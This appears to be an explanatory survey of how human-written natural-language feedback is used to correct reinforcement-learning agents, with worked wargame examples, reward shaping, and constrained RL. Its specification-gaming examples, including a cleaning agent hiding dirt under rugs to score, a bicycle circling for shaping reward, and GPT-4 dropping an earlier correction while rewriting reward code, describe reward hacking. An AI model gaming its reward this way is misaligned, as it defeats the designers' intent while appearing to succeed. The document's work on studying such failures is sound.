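# Correcting reinforcement-learning agents with human-written natural-language feedback

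## Reinforcement learning and the kinds of written correction

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, and the program's designers decide which events earn it. Programs trained this way have beaten champions at Go and controlled the plasma in fusion reactors. Some also earn their reward in ways nobody wanted, and a person watching can usually describe the fault in a sentence. Researchers who work on written correction study how such a sentence can change what the program does next. The program has far more to work out if the person writes "that was bad" than if they write "stay off that road".

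### States, actions and returns

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in a world called its environment. At each step the agent observes the state, a description of the environment at that moment, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which may be negative. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. The agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that gives each possible action a probability. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a home robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot gets positive rewards for bringing the mug closer to the sink and negative rewards for breaking it.

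Training changes the policy so that the return goes up. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step it adjusts the estimate, in the notation of Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

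Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent just found and what it expected. Over many episodes, the reward at the end of a route comes to affect the estimates at its beginning, where the agent has to choose. In this formula, only r represents what the designers want.

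### What the reward leaves out

For example, an agent might drive a vehicle in a wargame, a simulated battle on a map of squares. It earns +10 for reaching its objective and loses 0.5 for every step. Later rewards count in full (γ = 1). The road through a village takes 4 steps, two of them inside the village, and returns 10 − 4 × 0.5 = 8. A detour takes 8 steps and returns 10 − 8 × 0.5 = 6. After enough episodes, the agent drives through the village every time. An expert who sees this writes, "do not go through the village".

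The system has worked as specified, but the designer specified only a quick arrival and took for granted that vehicles should keep away from civilians. Dharna and colleagues trace many surprising behaviours to this tension between a designer's implicit goals and the agent's explicit objective. They point out that a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise visible clutter may push things under the table. They write that such methods often give "what you asked for but not what you wanted". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that earns reward for covering users on the ground and hovers near them while its battery drains to a dangerous level.

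Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, deliberately built such a gap. A small agent moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty, and can either carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The reward counts the squares that a sensor reads as clean, but the sensor cannot detect dirt under rugs. After 500 episodes, the agent scored 23 out of a possible 24, having covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin. Osei also tested two hand-programmed policies on 20 random layouts. The one that hid dirt averaged 24.0, and the one that disposed of it averaged 23.9, so no amount of training on that reward will give an agent a reason to prefer the bin. The wargame's reward measures arrival and speed correctly but has no term for the village, so more training there also only strengthens the agent's preference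 for the road.

The obvious remedy is to write a fuller reward in the first place, but Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* why the work keeps growing. People care how an agent does a task as well as whether it finishes. A designer can reuse one reward for finishing, but has to write another for each new wish about how the task is done. In the wargame, reaching the objective is worth the same on every mission, while one commander wants the village spared and the next wants the vehicle to stay in sight of a convoy. Plain language is attractive here because a commander can express such a wish without writing code.

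### Five kinds of remark

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied what people write when no form is prescribed. They had 104 pairs of people play ten rounds of a game. One player, the learner, steered a robot that collected coloured shapes. The other, the teacher, could see what each shape was worth and sent chat messages after every round. The researchers sorted the messages into three forms. Evaluative feedback judges what the learner did ("Not a good move"), imperative feedback names what the learner should have done ("Top left would have been better"), and descriptive feedback concerns features of the world ("I think Yellow is bad"). Evaluations appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34% and imperatives in 6%, with some rounds containing more than one form. Teachers began with descriptions and moved to evaluations as their learners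 improved. Imperatives were probably rare partly because of the game, as Sumers and colleagues note, since spelling out the best path among scattered shapes is harder than naming a good colour. Imperatives would be easier to write in a task with only two routes.

Experts also forbid things and lay down rules, so the village calls for five kinds of remark.

An evaluation such as "that was bad" takes the expert the least effort. It covers the whole episode, so the agent has to work out which part was at fault. The vehicle took the short road, entered the village, left it and arrived early, and any of these could have displeased the expert. If the agent attributes the criticism to the early arrival, it may learn to drive too slowly.

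An instruction such as "go round" tells the agent what to do on the current map. Najar and Chetouani call such advice contextual because part of its meaning depends on the situation in which the teacher gives it. The agent has to work out from that situation what to go round and on which side. If it stores only the manoeuvre, it cannot apply the instruction on a map where the road forks differently.

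An expert who writes a description, such as "villages hold civilians", gives the agent a reason and leaves it to draw the conclusion. The agent has to connect civilians with harm, recognize harm as something to avoid, and decide how much delay to accept to avoid it. The detour lowers the return by 2 points, and the description contains no number to weigh against that loss. "Entering a village is very bad" would also be a description, but it would describe the expert's values instead of the world, and the agent could skip most of those steps.

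The prohibition that the expert did write, "do not go through the village", forbids one act without specifying what to do instead. The agent may take the detour, wait, or give up the mission. It must also decide whether "the village" means this one or any village, and whether a square on the outskirts counts. Sumers and colleagues would classify the sentence as an imperative, a category that in their scheme includes statements of what the learner should not have done. Yet their example of a description, "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", expresses nearly the same kind of wish, so the two forms differ more in wording than in intention.

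Warnings can help a learner. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) gave players of simple video games advice from earlier players. In four of the games, those who had read a warning about a danger died between 37% and 67% less often. This held for both people and a computer model of a learner. But a player who dies loses the game anyway, so these warnings helped the learner reach a goal it already had. The expert's prohibition requires the vehicle to give up 2 points of reward it would otherwise receive, which is harder to achieve with a sentence.

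A general rule, such as "keep out of built-up areas unless ordered in", applies even to maps the expert has never seen. Najar and Chetouani class such rules as general advice, which makes sense without reference to a particular moment. The first working advice-taking system, from 1981, already used rules of this kind for a card game, written as expressions in the programming language LISP. The agent still has to recognize when a rule applies, which here means telling a built-up area from a few barns and an order from a suggestion.

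### Instructions against descriptions

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) give a fairly exact analysis of the choice between telling an agent what to do and telling it what matters. Their mushroom-picking task has nine kinds of mushroom, each with a colour and a texture, and a mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its features. A learner picks one mushroom from a patch containing three kinds, and a speaker who knows the values may send one message beforehand. An instruction names a mushroom to pick. A learner who takes it literally picks that mushroom whenever it is there and otherwise picks at random, so the instruction is a partial policy. A description gives the value of one feature, for instance that blue is worth −2, and so gives partial information about the reward function.

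Which is better depends on how many patches the learner will visit with that one message in hand. Sumers and colleagues call this number the horizon, H, and treat it as a measure of the learner's autonomy. The speaker knows the first patch but not the later ones, so the worth of a message is a weighted average:

U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

U_present is the reward that the message brings in the current patch, and U_future is its average reward in randomly drawn patches. When H = 1, only the current patch counts, and an instruction names the best mushroom, so no message does better. As H grows, U_future dominates and descriptions bring more reward than instructions, because a feature appears in many more patches than a particular mushroom does. In one simulated case, the speaker with a long horizon describes green, a colour that is irrelevant to the first patch.

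People behave roughly as the formula predicts. Ninety-nine participants each advised 28 imaginary tourists by choosing messages from menus, for a total of 2,772 messages. They favoured instructions for tourists with a single patch to visit and descriptions for those with further patches ahead, and 96 of the 99 used both. A "pragmatic" learner uses the speaker's choice of one message over the other options to infer how far ahead the speaker was thinking. An instruction suggests that the speaker was thinking of the case at hand, and a description suggests that the speaker was thinking further ahead. The pragmatic learner's expected score in new patches was 0.94 points per patch, compared with 0.79 for a literal learner and 1.75 for one that knew all the values. When the learners then also learned from their own picks, their total shortfall against the best choices after 25 picks was 12.14 points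 for a learner without any message, 10.23 for the literal learner and 9.55 for the pragmatic one.

Applied to the wargame, the analysis favours "go round" if the vehicle will drive this one map under supervision, and something like "villages are to be avoided, even if that causes delay" if it will drive many maps alone. The comparison is loose, because each mushroom pick is a single decision that doesn't affect the next, whereas the vehicle has to plan a route. The mushroom learner also started with the meaning of every word and received a number with each description, while a vehicle told "villages hold civilians" would have neither advantage. A prohibition doesn't fit neatly into either category. It restricts the policy, as an instruction does, but if "the village" stands for villages in general, it applies as widely as a description.

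### Demonstrations, preferences and commands

Written correction is one of several ways to teach an agent, and the others have different weaknesses. Najar and Chetouani distinguish demonstration from advice by whether the teacher performs the task, since an adviser need not be able to drive the vehicle. An expert who drives the detour shows the agent a complete, workable route, but the agent must guess whether the reason was the village, a bridge or a preference for the left side of the map. *Show or Tell?* (2020), an experiment with human teachers, found that demonstration was robust but unspecific. Language was more precise when it worked, but it relied on what teacher and learner could both see. Teachers who wrote often named the most valuable objects immediately and mentioned the worthless ones late or never.

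A preference is a choice between two recordings. The expert watches the village run and the detour and marks the detour as better. The recordings also differ in length and scenery, so one choice doesn't show that the village was the reason, and the agent needs many pairs to work that out. Most training of language models on human feedback uses such comparisons, although Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, regard them as a very limited way for people to express themselves.

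Some evidence suggests that agents learn more from judgements about features than from judgements about single runs. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), a team again led by Metz trained agents on six types of feedback in ten simulated environments, and the types that attach a value to a whole class of situations generally did best. However, a program generated all of the feedback from a known reward, and the "descriptions" were averages over clusters of similar moments, not sentences written by people. The study also uses "correction" to mean an improved stretch of behaviour, whereas below it means a written statement.

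Commands differ from corrections in their timing. Someone who types "reach the bridge without entering the village" before the first episode is setting the task. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) divides the literature into studies in which people write the task beforehand and then take no further part, and studies in which they comment while the agent learns. Someone writing a correction has seen the agent act and can address the actual fault, but the remark may make sense only alongside the behaviour that prompted it.

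### Who writes the feedback

In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use one name for all methods in which an agent improves through feedback in words, whether from a person, another program or the agent itself. Much of that work uses feedback written by a language model, which is easy to produce in any quantity. Results with model-written feedback may not hold for human-written feedback.

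In a video-game experiment by Colas and colleagues, an artificial learner that infers the rules of a game and plans with them gained less from human-written advice than from model-written advice. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the gains over no advice were 0.04 and 0.088. Human learners gained from both kinds of advice, with no significant difference. The artificial learner's gap remained when a model wrote its advice from games that human players had played, so better knowledge on the models' side does not explain it. The cause seems to be the way people write. They wrote that "orange is like terminator", recommended patience or reported that they had been confused, and human readers could use such remarks but the artificial learner could not. About 11% of the human messages also contained errors. These messages were advice to strangers about to start a game, so they are not strictly corrections,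 but an expert typing between two runs of a wargame is unlikely to write more tidily.

### Where a correction can enter

Once designers have interpreted a written correction, they can use it to change the reward, to limit the agent's behaviour, or to change how the agent chooses actions. Najar and Chetouani list four stages at which advice can act: the reward, the value estimates, the policy and the individual decision. For written corrections, it is more useful to group the last three together and treat limits on behaviour as a separate category.

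The first place is the reward. The designers subtract points for each step inside the village, or they train a reward model, a learned function that predicts how good a person would judge a situation to be. The agent then weighs entering the village against everything else that adds or subtracts points. In a second version of the cleaning agent, Osei took off 2 points each time the agent covered dirt, and 2 more if it still held undelivered dirt at the end. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. The improvement cannot be credited to the penalty alone, because half of every batch of training data in this version came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which the first agent never had.

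The second place is a constraint, which limits how often the vehicle may enter the village and stays separate from the reward, so a quick arrival cannot offset an entry. The third is the policy itself. The designers can directly lower the probability of turning onto the village road, for instance through policy shaping, which combines the agent's own probabilities with those that the advice recommends, or they can include the expert's sentence in the policy's input. How long the correction lasts depends on the method. Tayal and colleagues point out that words supplied only as input while a model acts guide that one episode unless something stores them, while words used in training alter everything the model does afterwards.

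## Turning written comments into rewards

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the designers turn "do not go through the village" into a penalty of p points for every step inside the village. The short road has two such steps, so its return falls from 8 to 8 − 2p, while the detour still returns 6. A fully trained agent takes the detour only if 8 − 2p < 6, so p must be greater than 1.

With a smaller penalty of p = 0.5, the short road returns 7, and the agent drives through the village as often as before. The expert sees no change and might conclude that the designers ignored the comment, when they had added it to the reward with too small a penalty. With p = 1.1, the road returns 5.8, and the agent switches entirely to the detour.

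The expert's sentence contains no number, so the designers have to choose the size of the penalty. The threshold of 1 comes from the map. The detour's four extra steps lose the agent 2 points, and the penalty has to make up that difference over two village steps. The threshold therefore has little to do with how bad it is to enter a village, and a longer detour on another map would require a larger penalty. Designers who do not want to assign the act a numerical penalty can use a constraint instead.

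### Rewards that guide without forbidding

Designers also add rewards to help an agent find a good policy sooner. This is called reward shaping, and it can accidentally change the agent's behaviour. The lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at its goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. Going forward and back therefore earns 1 point, and the agent can repeat this forever without reaching the goal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm saw a similar problem when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving towards its goal but did not punish it for moving away. It circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

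Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards avoid this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward to each move from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the discount factor γ is 1 and the potential Φ rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the bicycle gains 3 points for each step forward and loses 3 for each step back, so the loop earns no net points. More generally, the value of taking action a in state s changes from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the ranking of the actions doesn't change, and neither does the best policy.

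For the village, this guarantee is a drawback. Suppose the designers give each village square a potential of −5 and every other square a potential of 0, with γ = 1. The vehicle loses 5 points when it enters the village, loses nothing more while it moves inside, and gets the 5 points back when it leaves, so the short road still returns 8. The potential may steer the vehicle away from the village early in training, but once the agent has learned what each route returns, it will take the short road. A plain penalty works because the vehicle never gets the points back.

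Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, adding potentials and multiplying the whole reward by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. An expert who wants to forbid something the best policy does therefore needs a reward without this guarantee. Potentials suit comments that help an agent reach something it is already rewarded for, such as "the bridge is to the east".

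Without the guarantee, bad feedback can also ruin a good policy. *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Nazir and Banerjee, 2025) added feedback directly to the reward of an agent driving on a simulated motorway. The feedback came from fixed rules that stood in for human judges, not from written comments. A balanced set of rules gave +1 for making no lane changes, while an aggressive set gave −2 for the same thing. Biased feedback lowered the average reward per episode by nearly 94% compared with unbiased feedback.

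### Inferring values from praise and blame

To set a penalty by hand, a designer has to decide which event a comment is about and how much that event should cost. Sumers and colleagues, whose game with coloured shapes yielded the three forms of feedback, built a program that makes both decisions. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of features:

R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a)

The list φ records which features are present, for instance a pink square, and the weights w give how much the teacher values each feature. The program has to infer w from the teacher's messages. It splits each message at punctuation marks and extracts from each piece a sentiment score ζ, which measures how positive or negative the words are on a scale from −30 to 30, and a list f of the features the piece is about.

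The contents of f depend on the form of the message. If the teacher writes "Top left would have been better", the program enters the features of the objects in that corner. If the teacher describes light-blue squares, it enters that feature alone. General praise or blame applies to everything the learner collected in the round. The program then uses Bayesian linear regression to adjust the weights so that f · w comes close to ζ, and to track how uncertain each weight still is.

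Suppose all the weights start at 0. With the settings that Sumers and colleagues used, a message that light-blue squares are valuable, with a sentiment of +13, raises the weight of light-blue squares to about 12.7. If the learner has instead collected equal numbers of two kinds of object and the teacher writes "Not a good move", with a sentiment of −10, both weights fall to about −9.6, even though the teacher may have disliked collecting only one of them. The program can separate their values only after rounds in which the learner collects them in different proportions. In the same way, "that was bad" would lower the value of open road as well as the village.

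Sumers and colleagues had 148 new participants teach artificial learners in live games. The program just described earned 34.7% of the highest possible score over ten rounds. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score after every round, had earned 44.3%. A "pragmatic" version of the program, which also assumed that a feature mentioned without any judgement is good and that unmentioned features do not matter, reached 42.8%. When a teacher typed only "pink circles", for example, it treated pink circles as worth collecting.

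These assumptions suit a game in which teachers mostly point out what is valuable, but they would work badly for prohibitions. "Do not go through the village" contains no word of praise or blame, so a sentiment scorer would probably rate it as neutral. The plain version would then assign villages a value of about 0, and the pragmatic version would assign them a positive value. A neural network that Sumers and colleagues trained on the human games, which scored 35.0%, mishandled descriptions with negative sentiment because few teachers in its training data had written any. An expert who corrects unwanted behaviour will often write such descriptions.

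Comments that judge parts of a run differently are also hard to turn into rewards. *From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) gives the example "the start is good, but the end is bad". A single sentiment score for the whole sentence loses the contrast. Splitting it at the comma, as Sumers and colleagues did, yields one positive and one negative score, but both apply to the entire run, so they largely cancel out.

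### From a comment to labelled squares

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues use a language model to work out which moments a comment is about. They tested the method mainly on a grid of 5 by 10 squares that represents a house, with four pieces of furniture or household objects as landmarks. The agent takes ten steps, each to the right or upwards, and should follow a target path that the person can see and the agent cannot. Each round of correction has five steps:

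1. The agent follows the path that it currently considers best, and the program records the squares it visits.
2. A person looks at the path and writes a comment, such as "Do not go below the sofa. The end was very good".
3. A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiment, receives the comment, the recorded squares, and the names and positions of the landmarks. It returns a list of squares, each with the label 1 (on the target path) or 0 (off it).
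4. The program updates its reward model with these labels.
5. The agent calculates the best path under the updated reward model and follows it in the next round.

When translating a comment in step 3, the language model first classifies it. For example, "To the left of the lamp is good" may praise a square that the agent visited or suggest one to visit next time. The model's instructions also include worked examples and specify the answer format. Squares have chess-style names, such as b3, because older language models confused the two numbers in ordinary coordinates.

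For every square, the reward model stores two numbers, a and b, which define a beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. Here it is the probability that the square is good. The distribution's mean is a / (a + b). Both numbers start at 0.5, so the mean is 0.5. A label of 1 adds 1 to a, and a label of 0 adds 1 to b. If the language model translates "do not go below the sofa" into a 0 for the square below the sofa, the numbers become 0.5 and 1.5, and the mean falls to 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. A second 0 would lower it to 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17, while a 1 instead would bring it back to 0.5. Because one label can change the mean this much, the agent can learn from very few comments, but a misread comment has as much influence as a correctly read one.

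The labels mark a square as good or bad but don't specify how many points that is worth. This doesn't matter in the grid, because the comments are the agent's only source of reward and every path has ten steps. It matters in the wargame, which already has a reward for arriving quickly. Suppose the wargame's designers subtract 0.5 from each mean, so that a square without labels counts as 0, multiply the result by a weight k, and add it to the reward. After one negative label, the penalty for each village step is 0.25k and the short road returns 8 − 0.5k. The agent takes the detour only if k is greater than 4, which is the earlier condition p > 1 with p = 0.25k. Further negative labels would bring the penalty per village step closer to 0.5k, so a weight just above 2 would eventually be enough. The designers still have to choose k, and none of the experiments by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues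 tests comments against a reward that favours the unwanted behaviour.

### What 26 people taught the agent

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues recruited 26 participants, most of them university students. Each participant gave two kinds of feedback on up to eight target paths, with four rounds of feedback per run. In four groups of runs, people gave the feedback, for a total of 772 pieces over 193 runs. In two other groups, a program supplied correct rewards. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent had learned the whole target path after four rounds.

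| Feedback on each run | Who gave it | Perfect paths |
|---|---|---|
| Free comments, after instructions on how to write them | Participants | 25.5% |
| Correct reward for every square visited | Program | 25.0% |
| Free comments, without those instructions | Participants | 0% |
| Overall praise or blame in words | Participants | 0% |
| Choice of the better of two paths | Participants | 0% |
| Correct total score for the path | Program | 0% |

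The most informative result is in the last row: the agent learned more from the comments than from the total score, even though the score was always right and the language model made many mistakes when it turned comments into labels. The comments helped more because the labels showed which squares were at fault. The program that supplied the total score, like the sentiment method, had to give every square on the path the same reward.

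Counting only perfect paths treats one wrong step in ten as failure, so the average number of wrong steps is a finer measure. That average fell by 42% after one comment from an instructed participant, and after four comments it was about a third of its starting value. At first, these comments worked better than correct rewards for every square the agent had visited. A comment such as "go above the clock" can also refer to a square the agent has never reached. After four rounds, the correct rewards had the lower average error, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

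Comments also worked better than preferences between two paths, but only when participants had received instructions. Of the labels from instructed participants' comments, 70.6% were correct, compared with 63.7% of the labels from preferences. The preference method labels every square on which the two paths differ, so it often labels squares that had nothing to do with the person's choice. Without instructions, the average error after four comments was not significantly lower than with preferences (p = 0.55).

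### Telling people how to write

The uninstructed participants wrote comments of the same length, about 17 words on average, but often included things the language model could not use. One wrote "follow the gray path until you reach the star", although the agent's task was to discover where the path and the star were. Others told the agent to return to its first attempt, which was not part of the language model's input.

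The instructions, two short lists, asked participants to name positions, either by step number or in relation to the furniture, and say whether they were good or bad. They also asked participants not to compare paths, mention the target path or the star, or describe movements such as "turn right later". The instructions raised the accuracy of the labels by 19.1%. Agreement between people who commented on the same room from the same starting point also rose, from 0.10 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 (no labels in common) to 1 (identical labels), so even instructed participants still pointed out very different things.

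Martín-Urcelay and colleagues then gave the same comments to other language models. With instructed comments, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest and weakest model, led to a perfect path in 9.8% of runs, and Sonar Reasoning, the best, did so in 31.4%. With uninstructed comments no model exceeded 8.8%, slightly below GPT-3.5 Turbo's result with instructed ones. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But no model can locate a star that is missing from its input. Designers could fix some of the other problems by including earlier attempts in the input.

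Comparing models also helps find labels that are likely to be wrong. When five models translated the same comments, 84% of the labels on which all five agreed were correct, compared with 43% of those that only one model produced. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues suggest keeping only the labels that a majority of models produce. Instructions also raised the share of labels with majority agreement from 48.5% to 73.3%.

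The writing rules would exclude "go round" the village because it describes a movement, but they would allow "Do not go through the village" if the village is on the list of landmarks. An expert looking at a map will mention whatever is on it, so the designers would have to list every feature that a comment might refer to.

### A robot arm and a Rubik's cube

The grid has few enough squares for the reward model to store a separate estimate for each. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also tried the method in two environments where this is impossible. There, they trained a small neural network to predict rewards from the labelled examples. The network also predicts rewards for states that nobody has commented on.

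One environment was a simulated robot arm with two joints that had to keep its fingertip near a target. The evaluator watched a video with a frame counter and coloured circles as landmarks, and could write "Go to the left of the blue circle" or criticise particular frames. The language model's input left out the target and the distance to it, so information about the target could come only from the comments. After ten comments, the agent's reward had risen by 40%. With ten choices between pairs of videos instead, the agent improved much less and at first kept repeating a movement with the arm fully bent. Training on the true reward worked better than either method.

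In the other environment, the agent had to turn a Rubik's cube until the front face showed an orange X made of five squares. An agent trained on a hand-written reward, with 2 points for each correct orange square, got stuck at three squares, even after the researchers adjusted its learning rate. An agent trained with ten comments produced the whole X. A person can respond to where an agent is stuck, for example by pointing out which corner is still missing, while the hand-written reward stays the same throughout training.

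Both results are weaker evidence than the grid experiment because one of the researchers wrote the comments and knew how the program would process them. In the cube task, each of the ten comments also restated the goal, an X of orange squares, while the agent that learned from preferences received no statement of the goal. Part of the difference between the two agents therefore comes from one being told the goal, which a command given before training could also have conveyed.

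On a second cube pattern, the Italian flag, the agent earned nearly twice as much reward with five comments as with preferences, but it levelled off at 6.67 out of a possible 7.88. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues think the result may have looked good enough to the evaluator, and a reward built from corrections stops improving once the person finds nothing more to correct.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Someone has to write new instructions for the language model in each environment, which is similar to writing a reward by hand. The model may invent an interpretation of a vague comment, and there is no mathematical guarantee that the agent will improve. The experiments used only judgements about states, although the researchers expect that the method could handle comments about actions, such as "go up 5 steps".

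### Rewriting the reward code

A language model can also edit the program that calculates the reward. For the village, it might add a line that subtracts points whenever the vehicle is inside the village boundary. Designers can read that line and see what p is, which they cannot do with a neural network. Tayal and colleagues say that such code must compile, run, and accurately reflect what the person meant. A computer can check the first two requirements, but somebody usually has to watch the retrained agent to judge the third.

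*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) includes an early test with human comments. Normally, GPT-4 writes reward code for a simulated robot, the system trains an agent with it, and GPT-4 then revises the code using an automatic summary of the training. In one experiment, the researchers wanted a humanoid robot to run naturally, which is hard to express as a formula. They replaced the automatic summary with their own comments, written as colloquially as possible.

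GPT-4 had written reward code that favoured speed, alternating legs and an upright torso. A researcher then commented that the robot's behaviour "now looks like duck walk", with the torso very low. GPT-4 doubled the reward for an upright torso and added a penalty for a torso below a certain height and a reward for height. The comment contained no numbers, so GPT-4 chose them all. The retrained robot hopped on one foot. After a comment about this, GPT-4 added penalties for uneven use of the legs and for fast rotation, but dropped the low-torso penalty and the height reward. When a researcher noticed and asked for the penalty back, GPT-4 restored it but not the height reward.

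Rewriting code can therefore undo an earlier correction when no one asked for that change. The researcher found the loss by comparing two versions of the code, but a military expert who only watches the agent might not notice it until the old fault returned. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' method carries less of this risk because the labels from earlier comments stay in the training data.

Twenty students who had not worked on the project then compared videos of two robots, one trained with the researchers' comments and one with the best automatically improved reward. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, although it ran a little slower and so did worse on forward speed, the automatic version's measure of success. The test covers one behaviour and one series of comments, written by the people who had built the system. *Text2Reward* (2023) reports that several rounds of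 human feedback on generated reward code also raised its agents' success rates, but according to Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, its researchers also wrote the comments themselves.

Later work has often removed the person from the feedback loop. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses an automatic evaluator to give the language model feedback on how to improve the code, partly to avoid human intervention. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (Afonso, Leite and colleagues, 2025), a language model adjusts only the reward's weights. The reward for the paper's racing agent had four parts, covering speed, leaving the track, position on the road and following the track's course. A person wrote the goal once, in words such as "drive as fast as possible without leaving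 the track". After each training run, a program sent statistics on the agent's driving to OpenAI's o3 model, which proposed new weights.

The share of test runs in which the agent completed a lap without crashing or running out of time rose from 9% to 74% after one round of statistical feedback, according to the paper's abstract. The detailed results give 12.4% and 73.6%. After five rounds, the share was 80.4%. The improvement shows that a language model can choose sensible weights when it is given the results of the previous ones. Because the feedback consisted entirely of statistics, the experiment did not test how well the model would understand an expert's complaint.

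Afonso and colleagues also had a human expert set the weights from the same written summaries, without seeing any video. The expert's first weights produced an agent that left the track in 6% of runs and ran out of time in the other 94%. By the fourth round of adjustments, the agent succeeded in 93.6% of runs, well above the language model's best. The expert then changed the weights once more, and the success rate fell to 26%.

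## Written prohibitions and rules as constraints

Designers can turn "do not go through the village" into a limit instead of choosing a penalty. The agent then collects as much reward as it can while entering the village no more often than the designers allow.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The standard formulation is called a constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost function to the reward, which assigns a positive number to each unwanted act, and a budget d for the total. The agent has to solve this problem:

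maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R(π) is the average return per episode under the policy π, and J_C(π) is the average cost per episode.

Suppose each step inside the village has a cost of 1. The short road then has a return of 8 and a cost of 2, and the detour has a return of 6 and a cost of 0. If the agent takes the short road in a fraction q of its episodes, its average cost is 2q and its average return is 6 + 2q. With a budget of 0.1 village steps per episode, the best q is 0.05, which gives an average return of 6.1. With a budget of 0, the agent has to take the detour every time. The expert almost certainly meant a budget of 0. If some entries are tolerable, though, an expert can judge a limit such as "one mission in twenty" more easily than a penalty in points.

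Most methods enforce the budget with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes as an adaptive penalty. The agent maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d), so each unit of cost takes λ points off its return. After each round of training, the program updates λ, in the simplest version as follows:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d))

λ rises when the agent exceeds the budget and falls when the agent stays below it, though never below zero. η sets the size of the change.

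Suppose η is 0.1, λ starts at 0, and the agent finds the best route for the current λ in every round. At first it takes the short road, so λ rises by 0.1 × (2 − 0.1) = 0.19 per round. After six rounds λ is 1.14. The short road is now worth 8 − 2 × 1.14 = 5.72, less than the detour's 6, so the agent switches. Its cost drops to 0, and λ falls by 0.01 per round until it is below 1. The agent then drives through the village once, which raises λ by 0.19, and 19 rounds of detours bring it back down. In the long run the agent uses the road in one round out of 20, the 5% calculated above, and λ stays near 1, where the two routes are equally good. Real training changes a neural network more gradually, but in this simplified version, designers who stop training at the wrong moment get an agent that drives through the village every time.

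With a budget of 0, J_C − d is never negative, so λ never falls. It rises until it passes 1, after which the agent always takes the detour. If the only road to the objective ran through the village, λ would keep rising until the agent gave up the mission.

The advantage over a fixed penalty appears on other maps. If the detour takes 12 steps instead of 8, its return is only 4, and a penalty of 1.1 no longer keeps the vehicle out of the village. The multiplier rises to about 2 without anyone working out the new threshold. However, a single budget for many maps can produce a result the expert didn't intend. Suppose the agent meets both maps equally often, with one shared budget of 0.1. It earns most by using the whole budget where the detour is longest, so it drives through that village 10% of the time and never through the other.

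### HazardWorld

The designers still need a cost function, and the expert has given them a sentence. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, trained a neural network to get from one to the other. They also built HazardWorld, a set of test environments in which the agent receives a written constraint at the start of each episode. The constraints are of three kinds:

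- Budgetary constraints limit how often the agent may do something, for instance walk on lava up to five times.
- Relational constraints set a minimum distance, as in "Water will hurt you if you are two steps or less from them."
- Sequential constraints come into force after some event, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

In the grid version, an agent moves around a map of 13 by 13 squares and sees only the nearest 7 by 7. It collects a ball, a box and a key, worth 1, 2 and 3 points, among patches of lava, water and grass. Each step onto terrain the constraint forbids has a cost of 1. In the robot version, a simulated robot with distance sensors drives to a goal among obstacles, some of which move.

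Online workers wrote the constraints, 984 for the grid and 2,381 for the robot. The researchers showed each worker a picture of the environment and specified the hazard to avoid and the limit, distance or triggering event. The workers then put these rules into their own words. Because they had not watched an agent do something wrong, their sentences are closer to commands than to corrections.

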